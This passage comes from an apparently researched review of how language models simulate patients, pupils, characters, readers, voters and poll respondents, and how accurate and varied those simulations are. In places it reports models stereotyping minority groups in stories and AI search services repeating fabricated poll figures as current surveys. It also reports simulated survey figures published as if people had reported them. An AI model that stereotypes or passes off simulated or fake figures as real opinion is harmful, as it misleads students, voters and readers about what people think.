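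Students may not notice these differences. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), 50 psychology undergraduates judged whether a person or GPT-4o had played the patient in short exchanges. They identified 81% of the human patients but only 42% of the GPT-4o ones. Students who had been told beforehand that computers tend to be formal and avoid fillers identified 52% of the GPT-4o patients, compared with 32% for the rest.

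### Pupils who know the answers

Simulated pupils have two main uses. New tutors can practise on them, for example by trying to re-engage a pupil who has stopped paying attention, and examiners can use them to estimate how hard a question is before giving it to real children. Both uses depend on the simulated pupils making believable mistakes.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders, with the instruction that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils averaged 69%, while the simulated ones scored almost perfectly and hardly differed from one another. On a measure of distance from the real distribution of scores, where 0 means identical, a separate group of real pupils was at 0.006 and the leading models were between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing came closer to real pupils than any of these models did, and more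 capable models did worse.

Like digital twins that show perfect knowledge, these simulated pupils struggle to reproduce gaps in knowledge. If 90% of real pupils can answer one question and 45% can answer another, an examiner can't tell which is harder from a simulated class that gets both right. Using a weaker model doesn't reliably fix this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier research in which strong models outperformed average students unless given guidance, while weaker models matched students only by coincidence.

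Simulated students need to make the same kinds of mistakes as real students, as well as score lower. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the bugs in GPT-4's simulated student programs with those in real students' programs. Without guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of errors. It did much better when researchers told it which errors were common and how often they occurred. A teacher who has that information can therefore get realistic mistakes, but simulation is a poor way to discover what pupils misunderstand. A trainee teacher who practised on the unguided version would learn to correct misconceptions that few pupils have.

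*StudentSim* (2026) reports that teachers in a study by Martynova and colleagues found simulated pupils too attentive, emotionally flat, too articulate and inconsistent from one reply to the next. A new teacher who practised on them could come to believe that a clear explanation is enough to hold a class's attention. *StudentSim* trains each simulated pupil on the records of one real learner, then tests it on other records from the same learner.

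That checks each pupil individually, but a class also needs a realistic range of ability. Thirty simulated pupils may have different names and hobbies but all perform like the same good student. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely checked whether the range is realistic.

### Who struggles and who helps in stories

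Teachers also ask models for stories, perhaps about a pupil who overcomes a difficulty in mathematics. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied what models write when everyday requests like this don't mention anyone's race, gender or sexuality. Some of the requests involved a difference in power between characters, such as a "star student" and a "struggling student", while others did not.

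Characters from minority groups were often missing from the stories without a power difference. They appeared more often in stories with one, but mostly as people who needed help, such as patients or defendants, and they were far more likely to be the struggling student than the star. A child who read many such stories might conclude that some kinds of children give help and others receive it. Shieh and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they analysed the stories without measuring their effect on children.

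### Chatbots that play historical people

Museums and schools use chatbots to let visitors and pupils question someone from the past. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes one at the Metropolitan Museum of Art that played Natalie Potter, a socialite whose wedding dress was on display, and another at the Dalí Museum that speaks as Salvador Dalí. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) covers HistoryLens, a platform that aims to develop historical empathy through conversations with historical figures.

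These chatbots may soften or modernise what people in the past believed, because post-training can push every persona towards the socially acceptable answer, as in Ziaei's survey question about domestic violence. A chatbot playing a nineteenth-century factory owner might express regret about child labour that the real owner never felt, and a pupil could conclude that people in the past shared modern values but lacked the power to act on them.

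But this is an inference from surveys of living people, and the museum projects did not measure it. Staying in character does not rule it out either. A chatbot playing a sacred Egyptian cat in *If These Walls Could Talk* refused to talk like a pirate, which shows that it could keep up a manner of speaking but is little evidence of whether a chatbot can keep up beliefs that its developers trained it not to express.

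*Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) found that strict protection against misinformation could make museum chatbots dull to talk to. It suggests presenting conversations as fiction and focusing on personal feelings rather than facts. This would reduce factual errors such as wrong dates, but it could make modernised attitudes a bigger problem, because visitors would then hear mostly attitudes. The paper also suggests creating separate characters for workers and factory owners, each giving their own side of a conflict, which is better suited to that problem. Pupils would at least hear a disagreement, even if both sides were milder than the real ones.

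History teachers can also have students examine the chatbot itself. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a chatbot for civil rights archives. Instructors are expected to have students check its answers against the original documents and compare them with historians' interpretations. This checking works best when plenty of documents survive.

### Do learners' beliefs change?

There is good evidence that generated teaching materials are skewed, but very little on whether they change what learners believe. Of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, 25 involved students in the evaluation. These studies measured how hard exam questions were, how well students performed and whether students liked the materials. None of the measures in the review covered students' beliefs about which groups get a disease. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether skewed cases affect clinical decisions.

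Two results make an effect plausible. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients changed their measured skills. Veenhuizen and O’Malley cite a pilot study in which medical illustrations showing a wider range of people helped learners recognise skin conditions on dark skin. But the first study measured skills, and the second used pictures rather than generated cases. A fairly cheap experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning students skewed or representative cases, then asking them to estimate prevalence and diagnose new patients.

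### Balancing the cases on purpose

Human-made materials are also biased. Veenhuizen and O'Malley note that medical textbooks have long shown too few people with dark skin and that anatomy books mostly depict men. Zack and colleagues compared GPT-4's cases with real patients, not with existing casebooks, so their results can't show that generated cases are worse than the ones they might replace. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, argue that actors playing patients can't represent the full diversity of patients and that models could probably cover more of it. A teacher can ask a model for a hundred different patients at almost no extra cost.

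Asking the model to be fair has worked poorly. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. Telling it to consider disease prevalence made little difference. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2025) had ChatGPT first state how common five genetic conditions were outside the groups historically associated with them, and then write new cases. According to Zouakia and colleagues, this changed the mix of patients but didn't make it match reality. They also describe a study in which prompts with explicit criteria for inclusivity seemed to produce more diverse cases, but a diverse set of cases can still misrepresent how common a disease is in each group.

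A better method is probably for the teacher to look up who gets the disease, have ordinary software draw each patient's age, sex and race in those proportions, and ask the model only to write the case. Like using real backgrounds in Argyle and colleagues' silicon sample, this corrects who appears but not how the model portrays them. For example, Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, for which the expert diagnosis was glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every White patient but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men, and otherwise favoured gonorrhoea. If a model with this tendency also writes the answer key, students will still learn the stereotype, even from a representative set of patients.

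Real data can also help with the portrayal. In *The Average Patient*, having the model put a real person's pattern of symptoms into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. It also produced patients who lacked some symptoms, so trainees would have something to find out.

Teachers sometimes have good reason to use simulated patients who don't match real prevalence. A class that sees sarcoidosis in its true proportions may never meet an Asian man who has it, so a teacher may want to include several to help students learn to recognise the disease in anyone. This is sound as long as the teacher gives students the real rates separately.

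## Simulated characters and audiences in creative work

Novelists have even less need than teachers for characters who match the real population, because readers rarely rely on novels for facts such as how common a disease is. The risk in creative work is that many people ask the same few models for a character, a plot or an opinion of a draft. If the replies are similar, the finished works may become similar too.

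People often use chatbots to generate fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found fiction, including role play and fan fiction, in more than a third of the conversations it examined. Writers who ask a model to invent characters start from its typical ones, and those who ask it to judge a draft as a reader would may cut whatever its typical reader dislikes.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The settings varied, but most of the stories they read had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and solves the problem by organising a community event.

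Norwegian stories included fjords, forest spirits and heroines called Freya, a rare name in modern Norway. Palestinian stories included olive trees. Fourteen of the 50 American stories were titled "The Last Train Home", and 20 of the Norwegian ones "The Whispering Pines". Nationality changed the scenery and the names (stereotyping), but the characters did much the same thing everywhere (homogenisation). In the best-known Norwegian folktales, by contrast, the hero leaves home, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back.

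Rettberg and Wigers used a minimal request to see what the model writes by default, and acknowledge that writers who develop a story in conversation with the model get more interesting results. They tested one small model and had no human stories written to the same request for comparison. They read the stories for four countries closely and only sampled others, so the shared plot is less certain than the repeated titles. Human stories can also follow a formula. They cite an analysis of 424 films made by the American television company Hallmark, in which 40% of the heroines return to the small town where they grew up.

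### Plots that recur

Repetition in generated stories, as in generated patient cases, is easy to miss when someone reads only one. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembles this. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery.

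Xu and colleagues then compared human stories with ones that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. They cut each story into short segments. For each segment, they had a model continue the story 20 times from each point before that segment, and had GPT-4 check which continuations contained a similar event. The event's score is −log *p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that contained a similar event, averaged over the starting points with more weight on early ones. An event found in half the continuations scores 0.7, and one found in 1 of 20 scores 3.0.

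Human stories scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. Llama 3's scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points when GPT-4 wrote the continuations instead, so the two models shared many plot elements.

The size of the human advantage depends partly on the scoring method. An event that appears in none of the 20 continuations scores 13.8, far above the 3.0 for an event that appears once, so the average is heavily affected by events that a small sample happened to miss. The method also compares human stories with the models' continuations rather than with other people's, so a twist that every amateur writer uses would count as unique if the models never used it.

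*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) also compared human writers with one another. It used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for 44 prompts, and stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote for the same prompts. Each test was to choose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. Software made most of these judgements, and agreed with human judges 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

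When a person wrote the first story, the software picked another person's story over a model's only 31% of the time. When a model wrote it, the software picked a second story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models.

A person's story can resemble a model's more than another person's, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose human stories are scattered around a centre, at an average squared distance of *V* from it. The average squared distance between two human stories is then 2*V*, while the average from a human story to one at the centre is *V*. If a model always writes the typical story, its story will therefore be closer to human stories, on average, than they are to one another. A simulated poll loses variety in the same way when a model gives its best guess for each respondent.

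These were amateur stories of 200 to 300 words, so the result may not apply to novels. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes other recent research in which AI stories explained their themes too much, tended to have tidy, single-thread plots, and covered a narrower range than human stories.

### What similarity scores miss

Many studies of variety compare texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that Wang and colleagues also used to represent meaning. For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

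(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to more than 70 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river and less often a weaver.

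Answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed Jiang's data to measure this effect. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but the original comparison made it look much larger. The current version of Jiang's paper describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

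Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. A river appeared in 80% of the metaphors for time written by 15 newer models. It is unknown whether people's metaphors would be more varied, since the river is a very old human metaphor for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

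Similarity scores also depend on what each text is compared with, so they mean little without a human baseline measured in the same way. For one set of human stories, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.83 between pairs of stories and 0.91 between each story and the group average.

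Embedding similarity can understate repetition as well as exaggerate it. A Norwegian story about a forest spirit and a Ghanaian one about traditional dances may have the same plot but few words in common. Xu and colleagues had four people judge whether 20 pairs of plot segments matched. Embedding similarity correlated with their judgements at 0.50, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's answers to the same question, though neither method measures the quality of a story.

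### Better stories, less variety

In the best-known experiment on writers who use AI ideas, individual stories improved but became more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Their ratings of usefulness covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a published book.

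| Change compared with writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The similarity increases look small next to the starting level of about 90. Doshi and Hauser note that unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Other papers sometimes misreport these percentages as the rise in similarity itself, which was about 1%.

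The benefits went mainly to people who had scored low on a short creativity test, while the most creative writers gained little. With up to five ideas, the low scorers' stories were as much as 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable by readers' ratings.

Each reader saw only six stories. Xu and colleagues suggest that studies disagree about whether models are creative because the same text can seem original to someone who has read few others like it and banal to someone who has read many.

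An invented example shows how the loss of variety grows. Suppose unaided writers choose equally among 50 plots, while a model suggests only five of them, all better than average. Two unaided writers share a plot 2% of the time, and two who follow the model share one 20% of the time. If a share *q* of all writers follows the model, the chance that two random writers have the same plot is

2% + 18% × *q*².

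This is 2.2% when a tenth of writers follow the model, 6.5% when half do and 20% when all do. The first users get better stories with almost no loss of overall variety, and later users still have a reason to join them. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which a choice that benefits each person leaves the group worse off.

### Whether selecting and rewriting is enough

Writers don't have to accept what a model gives them, and their choices could restore variety. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recorded those choices in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

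Autocomplete in effect simulates the writer, because the model predicts what that person is about to write. For Indian participants, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and always Christmas for a festival. Its first suggestion for a celebrity never matched the one they finally wrote about.

Participants rejected 88% of the suggestions. Indian writers changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 64% of their tasks, slightly more often than Americans did. But the model supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' finished pieces and 42% in the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

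Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to identify a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% on unaided pieces to 84% on those written with suggestions. For the emails, which weren't about food or festivals, it fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. The suggestions had therefore changed how people wrote as well as the subjects they chose. Descriptions of Diwali, for example, tended to focus less on religious rituals and more on sweets and family gatherings.

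The participants earned $2 for short pieces with a minimum length, so they had a reason to accept help and finish quickly. A novelist would probably be more selective. But the experiment shows that a writer can reject most suggestions and still produce a text that is half written by the model. Suggestions may also shift writers' own opinions.

### Simulated readers

A writer can ask a model to react to a draft as a teenager, a crime fan or a whole panel of readers. If the simulated panel doesn't reproduce the disagreement among real readers, it can mislead the writer even when its typical reaction is right. Suppose 25 of 100 readers would give one draft five stars and the rest would give it two, while all 100 would give another draft three. The second draft has the higher average and the higher most common rating, but a publisher may well prefer the first because only that draft has enthusiastic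 readers.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, including some designed as judges and some that developers use in post-training. The models' scores matched the human averages less well when people disagreed strongly or when the replies were of similar quality. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because small differences between similar averages are mostly noise. But a writer who uses a model to choose between two decent drafts is also asking it to compare texts of similar quality.

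*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between a model's scores and those of human reviewers. When a piece of creative writing had to score at least 4 for both logic and originality, the model passed three of the 150 pieces that should have counted as creative. A lower threshold would have passed more pieces, but the weak correlation suggests that the model still wouldn't have identified the creative ones reliably.

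If many writers each publish whichever of ten drafts the same model ranks highest, their work should become more alike, even if they wrote every draft themselves. Human editors share tastes too, but they probably differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do. This is a prediction based on how selection works, and the studies of model judges did not test it.

Simulated readers may be more useful if they are based on how real people read. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) does this for science news by grouping simulated readers according to how real participants answered questions before and after reading, including how often they said they didn't know. Each simulated reader must then answer from a compressed, imperfect memory of the article, which addresses the problem of simulated people knowing too much.

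Anyone testing a panel also needs to check whether its personas improve its predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) uses past experiments by the website Upworthy, which measured how real visitors responded to different headlines. It compares a panel of ten personas with a generic reader that produces the same number of scores. If the generic reader predicts the winning headlines equally well, the panel's variety does not make it more accurate.

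### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers converged because they all received ideas from the same prompt. They created ten personas with different cultures, tastes and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plot ideas as each persona. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for ideas from a generic prompt. They then had 97 people write stories with no AI ideas, one idea or up to five, drawn at random from the personas' ideas.

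Stories written with these AI ideas were no more alike than stories written without them. Their similarity to the group average was 90.1 with one idea and 90.2 with up to five, compared with 90.6 for unaided writers. The study was small, but its margins of error roughly rule out increases as large as the ones Doshi and Hauser found. The evidence that AI ideas made stories more varied is much weaker, because that effect appeared clearly in only some of the analyses, and only for writers offered one idea.

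The personas may not account for all of the extra variety. Each persona produced its ideas in a single request, which tends to increase variety by itself, while the generic ideas came from 30 separate requests to an older model. Wan and Kalman measured how varied the stories were, but not how much readers liked them.

Personas can also add variety through stereotypes. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and wrote about inflatable balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena from North America. Everyday details like those in Wang and colleagues' personas could add variety with less risk of stereotyping.

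Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), adding an individual author's biography to each request reduced the similarity of texts modelled on prize-nominated fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. The generated texts were more varied than human ones in the same genre but still did not cover the same range. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including asking models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

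Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid and changing the temperature did little to make stories more varied. Prompting a model for several answers with their probabilities, a method called Verbalized Sampling, did better in Zhang and colleagues' tests of creative writing.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 versions of each segment of a story and used software to keep the least predictable one. This raised the story's score by 5.3 points but took about 2,000 times as many requests. On a stricter version of the test, a human story from the same prompt still scored 6.4 points higher.

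Using several assistants with different roles might also expose writers to more ideas, although *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that extra assistants can be distracting. Writers can't easily tell whether any of these methods is working, because they don't see what the model suggests to other writers. The company that runs a writing tool can compare suggestions across users, and it can vary the tool's hidden instructions without asking writers to do anything.

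## How simulated opinion changes what people believe others think

Most people see little of what the wider public thinks, so they infer it from polls, news reports and conversations with the few people they know. Language models now supply some of those polls and conversations. If the models simulate people inaccurately, they could mislead real people about what others believe.

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. A voter's own view of a new tax is a first-order belief, and her guess that most of her neighbours oppose it is a second-order one. The guess can affect whether she puts up a sign, argues about the tax at dinner or votes, even if it is wrong.

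### Being wrong together

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people misjudge what others in their group think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) recounts the classic study, in which Prentice and Miller (1993) found that Princeton University students consistently overestimated how comfortable their fellow students were with alcohol. In a made-up example, students' own comfort averages 5 on an 11-point scale, but each of them thinks the average student is at 7. Students who feel uneasy about drinking keep quiet, and other students mistake their silence for comfort.

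A mistaken belief about what others think can become true if people change their own views to match it. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) reports that when Prentice and Miller questioned the students again in December, the men's private attitudes had moved towards the norm they had imagined. If everyone in the example moves from 5 to 7, the estimate of 7 becomes correct, although it was wrong at the start. A wrong poll figure could in principle shift opinion in the same way, and a later poll of real people would then seem to confirm it.

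*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes survey evidence that American partisans overestimate the other party's willingness to subvert democracy for its own benefit. Partisans who expect the other party to break the rules may feel justified in breaking them first.

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think sometimes changes their behaviour. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* cites several experiments in which people acted differently soon after learning what others privately thought. But *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines data in which reading a page stating the true level of public support for climate action shifted people's beliefs about others by 0.35 standard deviations and their own intentions by less than 0.01. So evidence that simulated opinion changes what people believe others think would not show that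 it changes what they do.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in research on this question. When Anthropic's Sonnet model simulated the same participants, starting from their earlier answers, the simulated participants' beliefs about others moved only about a fifth as much as the real participants' did.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 elections

Simulated polls are easiest to check in elections, because the real result arrives on a known date. Most earlier tests used past elections, whose results might have been in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by finalising its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the November vote. The researchers adjusted a detailed population table to match the 2024 results and recent figures on party identification. They then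 drew 1,000 personas per state from it and asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

They then compared the forecasts and same-day polling averages with preliminary election results. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

| 14 Senate races | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
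|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error apart from that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two because the squared error equals the squared lean plus the variance of the remaining errors. About two-thirds of the simulation's disadvantage in squared error came from its stronger lean. The polls were not very accurate either, and 14 races in one year are too few to show how large the gap would usually be. The result suits Verasight's business, but the researchers had reason to give the method a fair chance because the pipeline was their own. They also consider elections close to a best case for the method.

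Compared with subgroup figures from the CNN Voter Poll, the simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right but made them too small. It did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Someone relying on it would have underestimated divisions in the electorate, whereas many of the simulated attitude surveys would have led them to overestimate those divisions.

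An academic forecast of the same year's House elections missed in the other direction. In *Polling Without People* (2026), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues gave simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The simulated voters then decided in separate steps whether to vote and for whom. They favoured Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A simpler version with only demographics was less favourable to Democrats than the polls, and the added detail moved the estimate well past them.

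The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the Senate forecast is measured against election results and the House forecast against polls. If House polls also leaned too far towards Republicans, the House simulation was less than ten points off. Even so, a newspaper reader who saw both forecasts couldn't correct them by assuming that simulated voters always lean the same way.

### When simulated figures reach the news

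In March 2026, the American nonprofit Heartland Forward published figures on maternal health from Aaru, a company that simulates thousands of people from demographic and behavioural data. *Maternal Health Poll* (Heartland Forward, 2026) begins by stating that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem. The accompanying press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) has a section headed "A Clear National Mandate" and mentions simulation only near the end, where it describes the research as a "simulation-based polling methodology".

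One of the figures is about experience rather than opinion. In the press release, nearly 60% of Americans "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were simulated, so the figure is a model's estimate of how common that experience is, presented as if people had reported it. The poll also shows at least two-thirds support for three policies in all 15 places. Americans may really agree that much, but simulations can also make answers look nearly universal when they aren't, as Smith reported from Pew's tests.

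Axios, an American news site, covered the findings on the day of the release. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that Axios first presented them as feedback from American adults. The Axios article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), now describes Aaru as an AI simulation firm and carries an editor's note about the change. Twelve days after the release, however, another Axios article, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), repeated the claim that 88% of Americans recognise the problem, credited the figure to the nonprofit and did not mention simulation.

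FiftyPlusOne, a site that combines polls into averages, responded by refusing to include simulated ones. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), it argues that a poll asks people what they think, while a simulation predicts what they would say. It also has a statistical objection. If *n* polls each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

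σ × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*].

If the error in each poll has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are unrelated, the average of ten polls has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.0 points with ten polls and still 2.8 with a hundred. Simulations that rely on similar models and similar published data probably share many of their errors, so averaging more of them would make the result look more certain without making it much more accurate.

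Real polls also share errors, as the common lean in the Senate averages shows, so simulated polls differ from them in this respect only by degree. The Verasight reports and FiftyPlusOne are not independent sources of criticism, because G. Elliott Morris co-wrote the reports and also writes for FiftyPlusOne.

### How far a false figure can travel

It is hard to trace a single simulated figure through the news, but two frauds in 2026, in which the pollster made up the results, show how quickly unsupported numbers can spread. The published accounts don't describe simulated respondents, so these cases are evidence about how figures spread, not about how accurate simulations are.

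In August, an unknown firm called Median Strategies reported that Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, was nearly 12 points ahead. Bass cited the poll as a sign of momentum. LAist, a local news site, reports that the poll also fooled the *California Post* and several television and radio stations. Bass's spokesperson said the campaign had judged the poll legitimate because multiple news outlets had covered it. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that in Wisconsin, the same firm gave one candidate for governor a 23-point lead in a primary she then lost by half a point. Axios says the false lead had reinforced a wider view that she was the favourite.

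A firm called Wedgewood Polls lasted longer before it was caught. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the *New York Times* cited around 15 of its polls between June and October. FiftyPlusOne also included them. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton write in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (2026) that they had checked the firm's methodology statement and confirmed that one of its named staff had worked in polling. They found the fraud after Wedgewood sent them raw data in October, and the firm confessed when they asked for comment.

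By then chatbots were repeating the figures. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI and search services to common questions about 63 races. Only 869 (0.6%) quoted a Wedgewood poll, including answers about 15 of the races, but many of the questions had little to do with polls. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. The services mostly cited sites that list or average polls, and never Wedgewood's own site, which made the figures look better supported than they were.

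These counts show that a baseless number can pass from a pollster to an averaging site and then to a chatbot, but not what voters concluded from it. The closest evidence of an effect is testimony from Mallory McMorrow, who had sought the Democratic nomination for a Senate seat in Michigan. She told reporters that the false polls drove away donors and contributed to her withdrawal, as Shmilovitz (2026) recounts in *‘It killed us’*. Donors may well have reacted that way, but struggling campaigns also lose donors for other reasons.

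### Simulated focus groups

A campaign can act on simulated opinion without publishing it. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, which Claudio Novelli discussed in the interview by Karpas, his team set out rules for when a party should use simulated focus groups. The team advises against using simulated groups to learn how voters feel about or understand politics, because people in a real group also reveal things through silence, embarrassment and body language.

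Testing a message or a policy position may be acceptable, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulation matches real voters. Brainstorming inside the party carries little risk, but a party that relies on a simulation to decide whether to join an alliance may not be able to undo a mistake. A persona that a chatbot invents is the weakest option. Digital twins of individual voters may be the most accurate but raise the most legal problems, so Novelli prefers simulated populations that match the statistics of the electorate without copying anyone in it.

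The rules are sensible, but the second condition is hard to meet. A party usually simulates a group because it has no real answers from that group, and without them it can't tell how accurate the simulation is. Allen Porter makes a related point in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article in a trade magazine for campaign professionals. A manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate will get a convincing reply that no voter gave. An absurd reply would do less damage because the manager would ignore it.

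Porter also cites an academic study that compared simulated answers with human answers from the American National Election Studies. In 48% of cases, the relationship between two variables differed significantly between the two sets of answers, and in nearly a third of those it ran in the opposite direction. A campaign testing messages needs these relationships to choose which message to send to which voters.

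Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, told Karpas that the larger danger is to shared reality. Politicians help set what the public thinks about. If they use a model to learn what voters want and then present its answers as the public mood, people may adjust to a mood that the model produced. Every step is plausible, and campaigns do use these tools. But the argument is about what could happen, and politicians were misreading the public long before language models existed.

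### Talking to a simulated opponent

Of the ways simulated opinion could change what people believe others think, conversation has the best experimental evidence. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues asked 1,983 American partisans to write down their position on a political issue and estimate how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Each participant then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it agreed with the participant.

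People saw the two parties as closer together after talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them. Their estimate of the gap was 9.6 points lower than that of people who had talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. The average estimate before the conversations was 49.5 points. Disagreement from a member of their own party lowered the estimate by 4.6 points, mainly because participants now thought their party was further from their own views. Participants' positions on the issue did not clearly move.

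The experiment randomly assigned Republican chatbots to agree or disagree, so their responses carried no information about real Republicans. People still updated their beliefs about Republicans. The result shows that a simulated person can change what people believe others think, but it doesn't show whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) compared people's estimates of the other party's views with that party's own answers. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to rate their own attitudes to environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5, then estimate the answers of a typical member of the other party. Each participant then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing such a member, and estimated again. The researchers also had the chatbots answer the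 same questions.

| Attitudes to green consumption (1–5) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average estimate by the other party | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot playing a party member | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Individuals' average error before talking | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Individuals' average error after talking | 1.05 | 0.54 |

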